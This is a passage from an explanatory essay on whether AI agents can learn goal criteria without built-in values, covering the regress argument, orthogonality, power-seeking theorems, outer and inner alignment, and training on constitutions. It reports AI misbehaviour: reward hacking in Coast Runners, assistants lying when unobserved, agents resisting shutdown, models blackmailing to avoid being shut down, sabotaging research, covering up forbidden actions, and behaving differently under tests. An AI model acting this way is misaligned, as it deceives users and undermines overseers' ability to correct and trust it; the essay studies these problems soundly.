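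A model's choices may also be a better guide to its preferences than what it says. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain results and inferred their preferences from those choices. The inferred preferences predicted the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. Researchers could run a similar test on the island agents by asking each one to rank towers, drawings and climbs before it started, then comparing its ranking with how it spent the thirty hours.

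## Whether goal criteria can be learned without built-in values

The island agents had no task and no reward, but they ran on a model trained on a lot of human writing about what people want. Every other learner so far also started with something that favoured some outcomes over others, such as a setpoint, an inherited evaluation or a formula for curiosity. An argument with roots in the eighteenth century suggests that every learner needs such a starting point, so its presence in all these cases may not be an accident of biology or engineering.

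### The regress argument

The argument has four premises:

1. An agent that pursues one goal rather than another needs something that ranks or weights the candidates.
2. A model that only predicts what will happen doesn't supply a ranking.
3. An agent can learn a ranking only from a signal that marks some results as better than others, and that signal has a source.
4. The chain of sources can't go back forever.

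If all four are true, every criterion an agent learns rests on at least one that it didn't learn.

An agent that picks its goals at random instead of ranking them still gives each goal a weight. The weights are all equal, which is not much use when there are so many goals. Twenty yes/no features allow 3.5 billion goals, so an agent that drew a new goal every minute would wait about 6,600 years on average for any particular one to come up.

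A map illustrates the premise about prediction. Suppose a driver's map shows that the coast road leads to a beach and the inland road to a forest. If she values the beach at 1 and the forest at 0, she takes the coast road. If she multiplies both values by −1, she takes the inland road. The map is equally accurate either way, so a more accurate map wouldn't help her choose between the two destinations.

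Pretraining teaches language models only to predict text, so to pick goals they rely on a rule in the software that runs the agent. This rule, roughly "do what is likely", turns predictions into actions. If it reversed the odds, a model that assigned building a tower ten times the probability of spelling its name would spell its name ten times as often as it built a tower.

An agent might also try to learn a ranking by watching people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't reveal what somebody wants, even to an observer who can predict every action. They divide a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella whenever it rains. At least three explanations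 fit:

| What she wants | How she plans | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To stay dry | Picks the best action | Takes the umbrella |
| To get wet | Picks the worst action | Takes the umbrella |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule for rain | Takes the umbrella |

The second explanation works for any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner $-p$ as the one that does with $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$. Reversing both parts then changes nothing:

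$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R)$$

Scientists often settle such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. That doesn't help here, because reversing both parts adds very little to the length of the description. The explanation in which she wants nothing can even be simpler than the true one, which has to describe both her wishes and her biases. (Simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the result holds for any reasonable language.)

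"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, which observation can't provide. People often agree about when somebody is behaving irrationally, so they must share some of these assumptions. A child who picks up her parents' goals therefore relies on a bias in how she interprets their behavior, as well as a motive to copy them.

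The last premise allows for long chains. The girl at the market stall learned to value coins, but she didn't learn to find food rewarding when hungry. Agents can also change their final goals deliberately. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes an agent that makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it in a deal. It has a reason to do so only because the deal serves a goal it already had. Even if the chain forms a circle, something outside the circle still has to supply the first reward.

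### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

Two claims by the philosopher David Hume lie behind this argument. The first is that facts about how things are can't establish how they ought to be without some further assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of this gap between facts and values. The second is that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. For example, someone who believes that a stove is hot will keep her hand away only if she would rather not get burned.

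Bostrom extends this separation to machines with his "orthogonality thesis", that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A superintelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system with an urgent goal of becoming stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

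The thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves, because a strong enough desire could override those beliefs, or a very intelligent agent might never form them. The thesis doesn't imply that every combination is equally likely or equally easy to build.

The regress argument rules out any agent that gets its goals purely from reasoning. The orthogonality thesis allows for such an agent, as long as another could be just as intelligent without those goals. This makes the regress argument easier to attack.

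### Selection before any goal

One objection to the claim that learning goal criteria requires built-in values is that natural selection has no goals, yet it produced animals that do. Suppose an office has equal numbers of two scheduling programs, and each month crashes destroy 10% of the copies of one and 20% of the copies of the other. After a year, 28% of the first and 7% of the second remain. The sturdier program now makes up 80% of the remaining copies, although nobody compared the two or preferred either.

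Freestone, in an essay on AI and evolution, concludes from this kind of process that self-perpetuation comes before every other goal. Freestone argues that a system that doesn't keep itself going won't be around to pursue anything else, so the behaviours that last are those that help the system continue. This reverses the order in the usual worry about AI, where a system that manages a calendar protects itself because it can't manage the calendar after someone switches it off.

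One of Freestone's examples is a glowing bacterium that lives inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid. Each bacterium constantly releases a signalling protein, which drifts away in open water but builds up in the squid's crowded light organ and makes the bacteria glow. The light hides the squid's silhouette from predators below, and the squid feeds the bacteria sugar, an arrangement that evolved without any bacterium wanting it.

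Evolutionary selection is an exception to the regress argument when the argument is applied to whole populations. Variation and unequal survival can produce a criterion where there was none, much as Ackley and Littman let selection shape what their agents found rewarding. But each individual inherits the result, so this doesn't show that an individual could learn a criterion from nothing.

Freestone's further claim, that self-perpetuation is the "final" or perhaps only goal, is less convincing. Chess players must breathe, but they don't play chess in order to breathe. The bacterium doesn't represent its own survival, so survival isn't its goal in the way that water is a thirsty rat's. How well a survival strategy works also depends on the surroundings. A program on somebody's laptop may survive because the owner finds it useful, in which case selection passes on the owner's preferences. Freestone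 also acknowledges that living things sometimes doom themselves, as when predators eat too many of their prey.

Training a machine to succeed at tasks is another kind of selection, and it can produce wants nobody specified, according to *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hard problems take persistence, so training that rewards solutions also strengthens whatever makes the machine persist. The supplement cites OpenAI's o1 model, which showed this persistence during a computer security challenge, although it was trained to solve general puzzles, not to hack. Human desires arose in a similar way and served reproduction well until people invented birth control.

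The simulated bird's rewards favoured novelty over worms, which shows that rewards can be quite different from the fitness they serve. But even wants that nobody specified depend on some standard of success. In o1's case, somebody decided which puzzles it would practise and what counted as solving them. The resulting wants may still be hard to predict and very different from what that person intended.

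### Whether curiosity and empowerment are enough

A learner may need only drives that favour no particular outcome. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, holds that the simplest and most important human drives are curiosity and empowerment, the drive to have more influence over what happens next. He doubts that drives like hunger and thirst, which fade once satisfied, could train a whole brain. He also considers curiosity and empowerment nearly unavoidable in general AI, because the real world provides no score and having more options helps with almost any long-term goal.

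Cannell argues that people learn most of their more specific wants. A baby tries to control whatever affects its surroundings, including its own arms and its parents' opinions of it, so it can come to care about status without a special drive for it. Nobody is born with a concept of death, but anyone who values having options will want to avoid death once they learn what it is.

Byrnes disputes this in an exchange with Cannell. He thinks the brain has many specific drives with separate functions, partly because a newborn can't calculate what will give it more control years later. Newborn bats flap their arms constantly and newborn humans don't, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age. Byrnes suspects that each species has innate drives to practise the movements it will need. Cannell replies that a bat's long arms are built to flap and a baby's short ones to flail, so the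 same general drive would make them move differently. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing young animals that have similar limbs but will use them differently as adults.

Play-fighting is harder for Cannell to explain. He describes a dog and a cat that regularly chase each other. The cat has learned to jump to safety because being pinned leaves it with few options. This explains why the cat tries to escape, but Byrnes asks why the two start a game when they could stay on the sofa. Practice may make an animal better at real fights as an adult, but a young animal has had no chance to learn this from experience. Byrnes also points out that rats without a cortex still play with each other, which suggests that play doesn't depend on sophisticated learning.

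Byrnes and Cannell disagree about whether people learn to want status. Byrnes argues that some people care far more about status than others, partly for genetic reasons, which would be surprising if everyone learned to want it because it is useful. Cannell answers that genes could set the balance between curiosity and the wish for control, and so affect how much a child comes to care about status. Both explanations fit a difference that runs in families, so such a difference alone can't show which is right.

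Cannell and Byrnes agree more than their argument about status suggests. Cannell accepts that humans have innate circuits for anger, empathy and sex, and he found it reasonable that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of code. Byrnes agrees that people have an innate drive for curiosity. Byrnes has the stronger argument about play, but Cannell may still be right that general drives account for much of what people learn.

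Even if Cannell were right about everything, a purely curious agent would still have a value prior, because it would favour outcomes from which it learns. It may also need something besides curiosity built in to find anything worth learning. Byrnes warns that a curious agent could spend forever computing an endlessly complicated pattern in its head. He thinks human babies avoid this because innate circuits draw their attention to faces and voices. Cannell expects empowerment to solve the problem, since a pattern in the agent's head gives it no control over the world.

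### Subgoals that suit most final goals

Bostrom's other thesis, "instrumental convergence", is that some subgoals are useful for so many final goals that most intelligent agents will pursue them. One is to stay in existence, since an agent that no longer exists usually can't advance its goals. Stephen Omohundro, who described these tendencies earlier, called them "drives". Bostrom finds the word misleading because people reason their way to such goals. Most adults file tax returns, for example, without having a drive to do so. If an agent could reason its way to these subgoals before it had a final goal, it could start acting sensibly without a value prior.

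Suppose an agent stands between two doors. The left door leads to a kitchen, and the right door leads to a hall that opens onto a library and a garden. The agent has to end up in the kitchen, the library or the garden and stay there. If each is equally likely to be the best place for this agent, the door on the right is the correct choice two times in three.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a much more general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider every way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the possible situations. If the three places have rewards of 5, 3 and 1, there are six shuffles. The kitchen gets the 5 in two of them. In the other four, the 5 is behind the right door, so that door is better. In larger worlds, the theorem applies when one branch contains a copy of all the long-run options in another. For an agent that maximises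 its average reward over time, at least as many shuffles then favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one.

The video game Pac-Man illustrates this. In one position, going left kills the player and leads only to a "game over" screen, while going another way keeps thousands of long-run outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

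Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by the best reward an agent can get, averaged over many reward functions, so unlike empowerment, it depends on rewards. If each place's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the kitchen, which offers only one reward, has an average value of 1/2. In the hall, the agent can choose the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3.

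The theorem covers only agents that act optimally in finite worlds they can fully observe, although Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behaviour. The theorem also counts every shuffle equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose reward functions at random and usually try to specify good ones.

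A more basic problem is that the theorem covers only agents that already have a criterion. An agent that prefers the kitchen should go left and one that prefers the garden should go right, but an agent with no preferences has no reason to do either. It would have a reason if it expected to develop preferences later and wanted to satisfy them, as a student may choose a broad range of subjects before she knows what career she wants, but then it would already value satisfying its future preferences.

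Such an agent would also need some idea of which preferences it was likely to develop. If it thought the kitchen had a 60% chance of turning out best, it should go left. Even treating all outcomes as equally likely to turn out best requires deciding what counts as one outcome. If the agent counts the kitchen with the radio on and the kitchen with the radio off as two outcomes, each door leads to two, and the right door loses its advantage.

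### Picks that become preferences

An agent with no reason to prefer either door could still walk through one. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this "picking" in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". As Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when their preferences determine which option they take, and they pick when they are indifferent. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone (2011) describes a person who picks as falling back on "a causal process unrelated to reasons". For example, a shopper facing a row of identical soup cans might take whichever one her hand reaches first.

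People often turn repeated picks into a policy. In a review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, Pettigrew gives the example of a shopper who always takes the left-hand can. An observer might infer that she prefers it, but she adopted the policy because she doesn't care which can she gets. She would presumably take another if the left-hand one cost a penny more. Her policy would be a preference only if she were willing to give something up to follow it.

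Some learning rules can bring about that change. For example, an agent might have a bag with one red ball, which stands for drawing, and one blue ball, which stands for climbing. Each day it takes out a ball at random, does that activity, and puts the ball back with another of the same colour. After ten days there are twelve balls, and every split from one red and eleven blue to eleven red and one blue is equally likely. In 6 of these 11 splits, at least three-quarters of the balls are the same colour.

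Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. The proportions eventually settle at values that depend on early luck. If the number of balls also determines how much effort the agent will spend on an activity, the agent ends up with a real preference for drawing or for climbing, although it began with none.

The rule for adding balls was built in, however, and the result depends on it. If the agent added a ball of the *other* colour each time, the bag would tend to stay close to half red and half blue. If it added no balls, each activity would keep a 50% chance. An agent can therefore start with no bias towards climbing and still come to prefer it, but only if it already has a rule that makes an activity more attractive each time the agent does it.

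Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser suspected that luck of this sort is fundamental, and that it may be "picking rather than choosing that underlies the very core of our being". In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit later examined decisions so big that they transform the person who makes them. She thought standard decision theory works mainly for medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very big ones need separate treatment. In a related essay, she argued that people can't justify their most basic standards by giving reasons, because something counts as a reason only within some set of standards. For example, a moral reason for being moral persuades only someone who already cares about morality.

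### Whether reason can find out what is worth wanting

Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, objects that this treats a person's values like the axioms of geometry, from which everything else follows and which nothing can test. She thinks values are more like a scientific theory, which scientists judge by its consequences and revise when it goes wrong. People who become disillusioned with communism, for instance, often question its foundations only after seeing where it has led.

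This kind of revision could eventually replace all of a person's values. Suppose a woman has five values, and each year she gives up the one that fits worst with the other four and adopts a new one. After five years she may have none of her original values. Ben-Menahem accepts that finding a result disagreeable is itself a value judgement, so the regress argument is right that the woman needed some initial values to judge anything. But it doesn't show that any of those values must survive, or that they form a permanent foundation for the rest.

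A more calculating agent might refuse to change in this way. Bostrom points out that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it usually has a reason to protect them. He suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what they are. An agent built with one exactly defined goal would have less to discover about what it values.

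Moral realists go further than Ben-Menahem. They believe that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone wants, and some also believe that anyone who fully understood these facts would feel motivated by them. If this second group is right, an agent could get a criterion for choosing goals by learning enough facts, and the claim that knowledge alone never supplies a ranking of goals would be false.

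The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case that makes this view attractive. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a mild ache on Wednesday. He knows exactly what will happen and how much it will hurt, but Parfit still thought the man's preference irrational. If Parfit was right, reason can criticise what people want as well as how they pursue it.

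Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner, and therefore intelligent in the sense that matters for the orthogonality thesis. An AI could likewise predict and plan very well while lacking whatever ability reveals moral facts. This reply defends his thesis but not the regress argument, which fails if even one agent can reason its way to a first criterion.

A realist still has to explain how a learner would discover such facts. A model that learns by prediction improves when events surprise it, but the man who ignores his future pain on Tuesdays predicts that pain correctly, so nothing would surprise him. Perhaps he could discover his mistake by reflection, as a mathematician discovers a proof. But an agent could accept the conclusion and carry on as before unless it was disposed to act on such conclusions.

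Kantians try to close that gap by starting from what it means to act for a reason. Someone who makes a false promise relies on other people to keep theirs, so she can't consistently want everyone to act as she does. Kantians conclude that she has a reason to stop, whatever else she wants. If she replies that she doesn't care about consistency, they can answer that someone who ignores it altogether isn't acting for reasons.

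The Kantian answer treats concern for consistency as part of being an agent, rather than something an agent has to learn. A Kantian would not call this concern a bias, but an agent would need it before it could reason its way to any goal. Consistency also leaves most goals open. For example, a rule against false promises doesn't help an agent choose between building a sailboat and a tower.

### Where a bias can sit

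The regress argument is often taken to mean that somebody must write values into an agent's reward. But a bias towards some goals can sit in several places:

| Place | How it favours some goals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Marks some results as better | Salt becomes rewarding to a rat that is short of sodium |
| Architecture | Makes some goals easier to represent, or some habits easier to form | A learner adds a ball of the colour it has just drawn |
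| Data | Shows what other agents have wanted | A model learns from stories in which people build towers |
| Environment | Puts some goals within easier reach | An island has cubes that stack |
| Selection process | Keeps some agents and removes others | An engineer keeps the model that solves the most puzzles |

Removing one source of bias often means relying on another. For example, a designer who drops the reward function and trains a model on human text relies on the preferences of the people who wrote the text. Sources of bias also affect each other, as when natural selection in a dry environment produces animals that find water rewarding.

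Suppose all five treat drawing and climbing exactly alike. Swapping the names of the two activities would then make no difference, so over many trials, about as many agents should come to prefer drawing as climbing. Each agent may still develop a strong preference by luck. But if 900 out of 1,000 agents prefer climbing, luck is not a believable explanation, and at least one of the five must be biased towards climbing. For the same reason, luck can't explain why the island agents mostly chose goals familiar from human life.

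Whether an agent can have "no value prior" therefore depends on what the phrase means. An agent can have none in the sense that nothing built into it favours a *particular* outcome, such as water or towers. An agent that follows learning progress comes close to this, as does the one with the bag of balls. An agent can also have goals that no designer specified, or lose every value it started with. A population can begin without any criterion and evolve one.

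An individual agent that starts with no rule for turning experience into preferences can't learn one from experience, because nothing would make one experience count for more than another. Moral realism is the only reply that might avoid this problem, since it allows an agent to discover by reasoning what is worth wanting. Even then, somebody or something would have to build the agent so that the discovery changed its behavior.

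## Setting the goal criteria of AI systems

People who build AI agents can't avoid biasing them towards some goals, but they can try to control which goals those are. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes defines alignment as building an AI whose motivations are the ones its designers had in mind. A machine that only wanted to invent a better solar cell would be aligned if its designers had intended that. Dale and Saad (2024) point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that researchers have paid much less attention to the separate question of which motivations designers *should* intend.

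### Outer and inner alignment

Byrnes identifies two possible points of failure, the reward function and the value function. An agent is outer-aligned if its reward function gives high rewards when the agent does what the designer intended and low rewards when it doesn't. It is inner-aligned if its learned value function correctly estimates how much reward a plan would bring. The agent tries to do what the designer wanted only if both conditions hold.

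A well-known failure of outer alignment comes from the boat-racing video game *Coast Runners*. The designers wanted an AI player to race around the course, but the game gave points for hitting green blocks, which reappear after a while. The player steered its burning boat in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again. Suppose each block is worth 10 points, a lap takes a minute and passes 20 blocks, and the circling boat hits 3 blocks every six seconds. Racing then earns 200 points a minute and circling earns 300. The value function could be perfectly accurate here, because circling does bring more reward.

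The designers could fix this by adding ten waypoints worth 20 points each, which would raise the reward for racing to 400 points a minute. Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop, in which designers watch the agent, turn it off, edit the reward and try again. He expects the loop to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat being turned off as an obstacle, since staying in operation helps with most goals.

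For inner alignment, Byrnes contrasts a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose a company trains a travel assistant on questions whose answers the company already knows, so it can deduct 1 point for every lie. The assistant could learn that every lie loses a point, or that only lies people notice do, and both lessons fit the training equally well. Later, a customer asks whether a hotel is quiet, and nobody will check the answer. If pleasing the customer is worth 0.3 points, a reassuring lie is worth −0.7 points under the first lesson and +0.3 under the second. The assistant may therefore have learned the wrong value for lying, even though the reward function correctly penalized every lie in training.

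Researchers also call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent pursues the right goal in training but pursues a different one just as competently in new situations. If the company had missed some of the lies in training, its reward function would have favoured the wrong lesson, and outer alignment would have failed too.

Byrnes treats the division as a starting point, partly because perfect inner alignment isn't always desirable. An agent that predicted its rewards with complete accuracy would expect more reward from hacking its own reward signal than from anything else it could do.

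### Drives that can be satisfied

If designers can't be sure that a reward is right, they might at least limit how much of the rewarded thing the agent pursues. A robot that earns 1 point for every log it stacks has no reason to stop, and will eventually cut down trees that belong to other people. If it is instead rewarded for reducing a drive, defined as the distance from a setpoint of 100 logs, the hundredth log earns 1 point and the next one earns −1, much as drinking past the setpoint gave an animal a negative reward.

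A full woodpile doesn't completely satisfy the robot's drive, though. Suppose the robot estimates a 1% chance that thieves will take 10 logs. Its expected drive is then 0.1, and a fence that halved the risk would reduce it by 0.05. If the robot has no other goals, it has a reason to build the fence, then a higher one. Its designer could add a penalty of 0.1 for the effort of each project, which would outweigh the fence's benefit, but a robot that expected larger thefts would build it anyway. People also burn the logs, so the robot has a reason to secure next year's supply. In a shortage, a steep drive could make it more single-minded than the robot that simply counts logs.

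A drive for the agent's own needs also gives it no reason to care about anyone else's. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tried to solve this by linking one agent's drive to another's. Their simplest world was inspired by experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, can eat food or pass it to a partner that can't get any itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

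In two of the four versions, the possessor's drive included half of its partner's:

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

If low energy is a drive of 1 and high energy is a drive of 0, the possessor gets a reward of 0.5 for feeding a hungry partner and 1 for feeding itself when it is hungry. Without the link, it gets no reward for feeding the partner.

Across twenty training runs for each version, possessors without the link rarely shared food, even when they could observe how hungry the partner was. Possessors with the link shared enough to sustain both agents. They tended to pass food when the partner needed it if they could observe its energy, and passed food indiscriminately if they couldn't.

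The result is unsurprising in this world, since a possessor without the link gained nothing by sharing. Yoshida and Man's third world is a better test. Both agents roam a field, and either can become too weak to move and need the other to bring food. A purely selfish agent might therefore benefit from keeping its partner alive, but again only linked agents learned to help. One linked agent carried a food pellet back to a partner that could no longer move.

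Linking a robot to a person would be harder than linking these agents, which had direct access to each other's internal states. Yoshida and Man suggest that future agents could infer such states from emotional behaviour. But a robot that judged distress from a person's face could reduce its own drive by teaching the person to smile, and outer alignment would fail again.

### A hand-designed cost module

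Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that designers write an agent's basic drives by hand and keep learning from changing them. The agent has a cost module with two parts. The intrinsic cost $IC$ is a fixed formula for the agent's immediate discomfort. The critic $TC$ is a trainable network that predicts how much intrinsic cost will come later. The cost of a state $s$ is their sum:

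$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)$$

The agent uses a model of the world to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, and carries out the one with the lowest cost. If a delivery robot predicts that a shortcut through a market will cost 1 for battery use and 5 for bumping into people, while the long way round will cost 3 for battery use, it goes the long way. Another module can change the weight of each cost term to suit the task, but can't rewrite the terms.

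The main attraction of this design is that experience can't weaken a drive that the designers consider essential. LeCun's paper describes an architecture but reports no experiments with it, so the best evidence for the design is that animals seem to have something similar. The rats that approached the salt lever combined an innate response to salt with a learned prediction of where the salt would come from.

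The intrinsic cost and the critic correspond closely to Byrnes's two points of failure. If the robot measures bumps with a pressure sensor, its intrinsic cost does not rise when it frightens people off the pavement. Byrnes doubts that anyone knows how to do much better. He imagines designers who have a 700-page philosophy book on what it means for an AI to act ethically, and says nobody has any idea how to turn it into code that outputs a reward.

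Researchers often settle for a goal that is easier to score. In "AI safety via debate", for example, two copies of an AI argue about a question and the winner gets a point, in the hope that the copy with the right answer will usually win. Even if the intrinsic cost is permanent, the critic still has to learn and could misjudge a new situation, as the travel assistant did.

### Selecting goals from learned concepts

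A trained system may already have a much richer concept of harm than any designer could write down, but it could understand what people want without wanting it too. Byrnes borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens announce that they created humans and had meant them to eat their children. People could believe the aliens and still resist any attempt to change them to fit that intention.

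Seth Herd's *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024) proposes choosing an AI system's goal from among the concepts it has already learned. Designers let the system learn by whatever method works best, pause the training, find its representation of the outcome they want, and make that representation its goal. Herd, an AI alignment researcher, compares this with teaching an alien what "kindness" means. If the teacher could only show examples of people helping each other, the alien might learn a slightly wrong idea, such as a disapproving notion of charity. A teacher who could read the alien's mind could instead wait until it thought of kindness and signal "that!"

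In rough outline, one version, which Byrnes devised for brain-like AI, would have the operators get the system to think about doing what a certain person asks. They would inspect its internal activity to check that it is thinking about this, then strengthen the connections from the active units to the value function so that the thought predicts a high reward. With an agent built on a language model, designers could simply state the goal in words.

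Herd argues for relying on learned concepts on the grounds that prediction teaches a system more than reward does. A system that predicts a picture can compare its guess with every pixel, while a reward is a single number. Herd acknowledges in the comments on the post that nobody seems to have compared the two rigorously.

A commenter there also notes that experiments in steering models through their internal concepts usually reach only about 70% accuracy on unfamiliar behaviours. Another objects that a concept with no link to motivation makes an unstable goal. For example, a boy whose mother tells him not to hit his friends obeys because he is attached to her, and her words alone would do little. Herd replies that a designer could set a goal's value directly, whereas a parent can only suggest the goal.

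A motivation that arises this way might not last, because the system's concepts will keep changing if the system keeps learning. Byrnes describes an AI that wants to do what its owner wants and at first thinks of the owner as having a single consistent set of wishes. Later it learns that people's wishes contradict each other and depend on the situation, and it is no longer clear what its goal refers to. Partly for this reason, Herd prefers the modest goal of doing what people mean and checking with them over an ambitious one such as human flourishing. People could then correct a concept that had drifted, if the AI still wanted to check with them.

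### Training on explained principles

Developers of language models mostly shape a model's goal criteria by choosing what it learns from. Anthropic has written a "constitution" for its Claude models that explains the values it wants them to have and why. Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* describes this document as the final authority on how Claude should behave.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasons make a difference. Earlier research had put models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by unethical means. In one, an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down and that the employee responsible is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of conversations and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging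 research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training material | Size (tokens, or word pieces) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |

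Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, although the examples closely resembled the test. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma worked as well as training on a set 28 times the size, even though the AI did not face the dilemma itself. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader set of tests.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour. The last row of the table complicates this slightly, because the advice barely helped before the final rewrite, in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution. The rewrite may have improved the reasons, the recommendations, or both, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

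In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, partly from science fiction. In one of the dilemmas, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

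Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover only a few kinds of misconduct. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey mentions attacks by Claude and other AI systems on real people's computers, as well as attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

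The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also saw narrow training fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never used blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. The success of Kutasov and colleagues shows that some training carries over from one situation to another, while Lindsey describes what usually happens.

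Lindsey also reports that the recent model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *Teaching Claude Why* trained models to explain their choices to users, but the more reasoning a model leaves unwritten, the harder it is to check whether it acts on the reasons it gives.

Models can also apply a written principle less strictly when it is one of many. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether an AI's answers broke certain rules. One answer recommended melatonin for a ten-year-old without suggesting a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule about regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when the same rule was part of a long list. All the models tested became less consistent as the list grew, almost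 always by becoming more lenient. Clearer rules and extra training helped, but prompting the models to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help. These were judgments of other models' answers, but developers use such judgments as rewards in training, so a lenient judge could teach a model to ignore a rule.

### Leaving final goals to people

The long list in that example was OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, so the model's goals are supposed to come mainly from the people it works for.

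According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the remaining limits. A model can follow instructions faithfully without taking them literally. For example, if someone who once mentioned wanting predictable hours asks for help comparing job offers, the model can give weight to the hours, as long as it says so and lets the person correct it.

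This arrangement should limit the damage from a mistaken goal, because a person can notice the mistake and change the instruction. It also means the designers don't have to decide what is worth wanting. But they still have to decide whose intentions count and what the limits are, and the model still has to learn to follow people's intentions and not just to please them. Armstrong and Mindermann's umbrella problem applies too, since a model can't infer what people intend from their behaviour without assumptions about how they plan.

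In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects that the five values often conflict, and that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. Those sections might have mattered most to an agent with nobody to serve. For example, Alfred, the shipwrecked butler, could try to guess what its family would want it to do on the beach, but the family may never have had any intentions for that situation.

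OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new document. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that it is difficult to measure how closely they follow it, because nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In one study, models that often reasoned about what a test was measuring respected warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they gave inaccurate estimates of how often each one would misbehave.

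### Whether to copy human social drives

People often behave decently without orders or supervision, so the drives behind this behaviour are worth considering for an AI. Byrnes is interested in them because he believes that rewards based only on visible behaviour will always produce badly misaligned brain-like AI, and that human social instincts respond partly to thoughts. For example, someone considering an undetectable lie may feel guilty before telling it. An AI travel assistant with a similar reaction would have a reason to be honest about a hotel even if nobody could detect a lie.

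Copying human social drives into an AI system would also copy the ones behind envy, revenge and favouritism. People with ordinary social instincts accepted slavery for most of recorded history. A designer could copy only the drives for sympathy and guilt, but those might not work the same way without the others.

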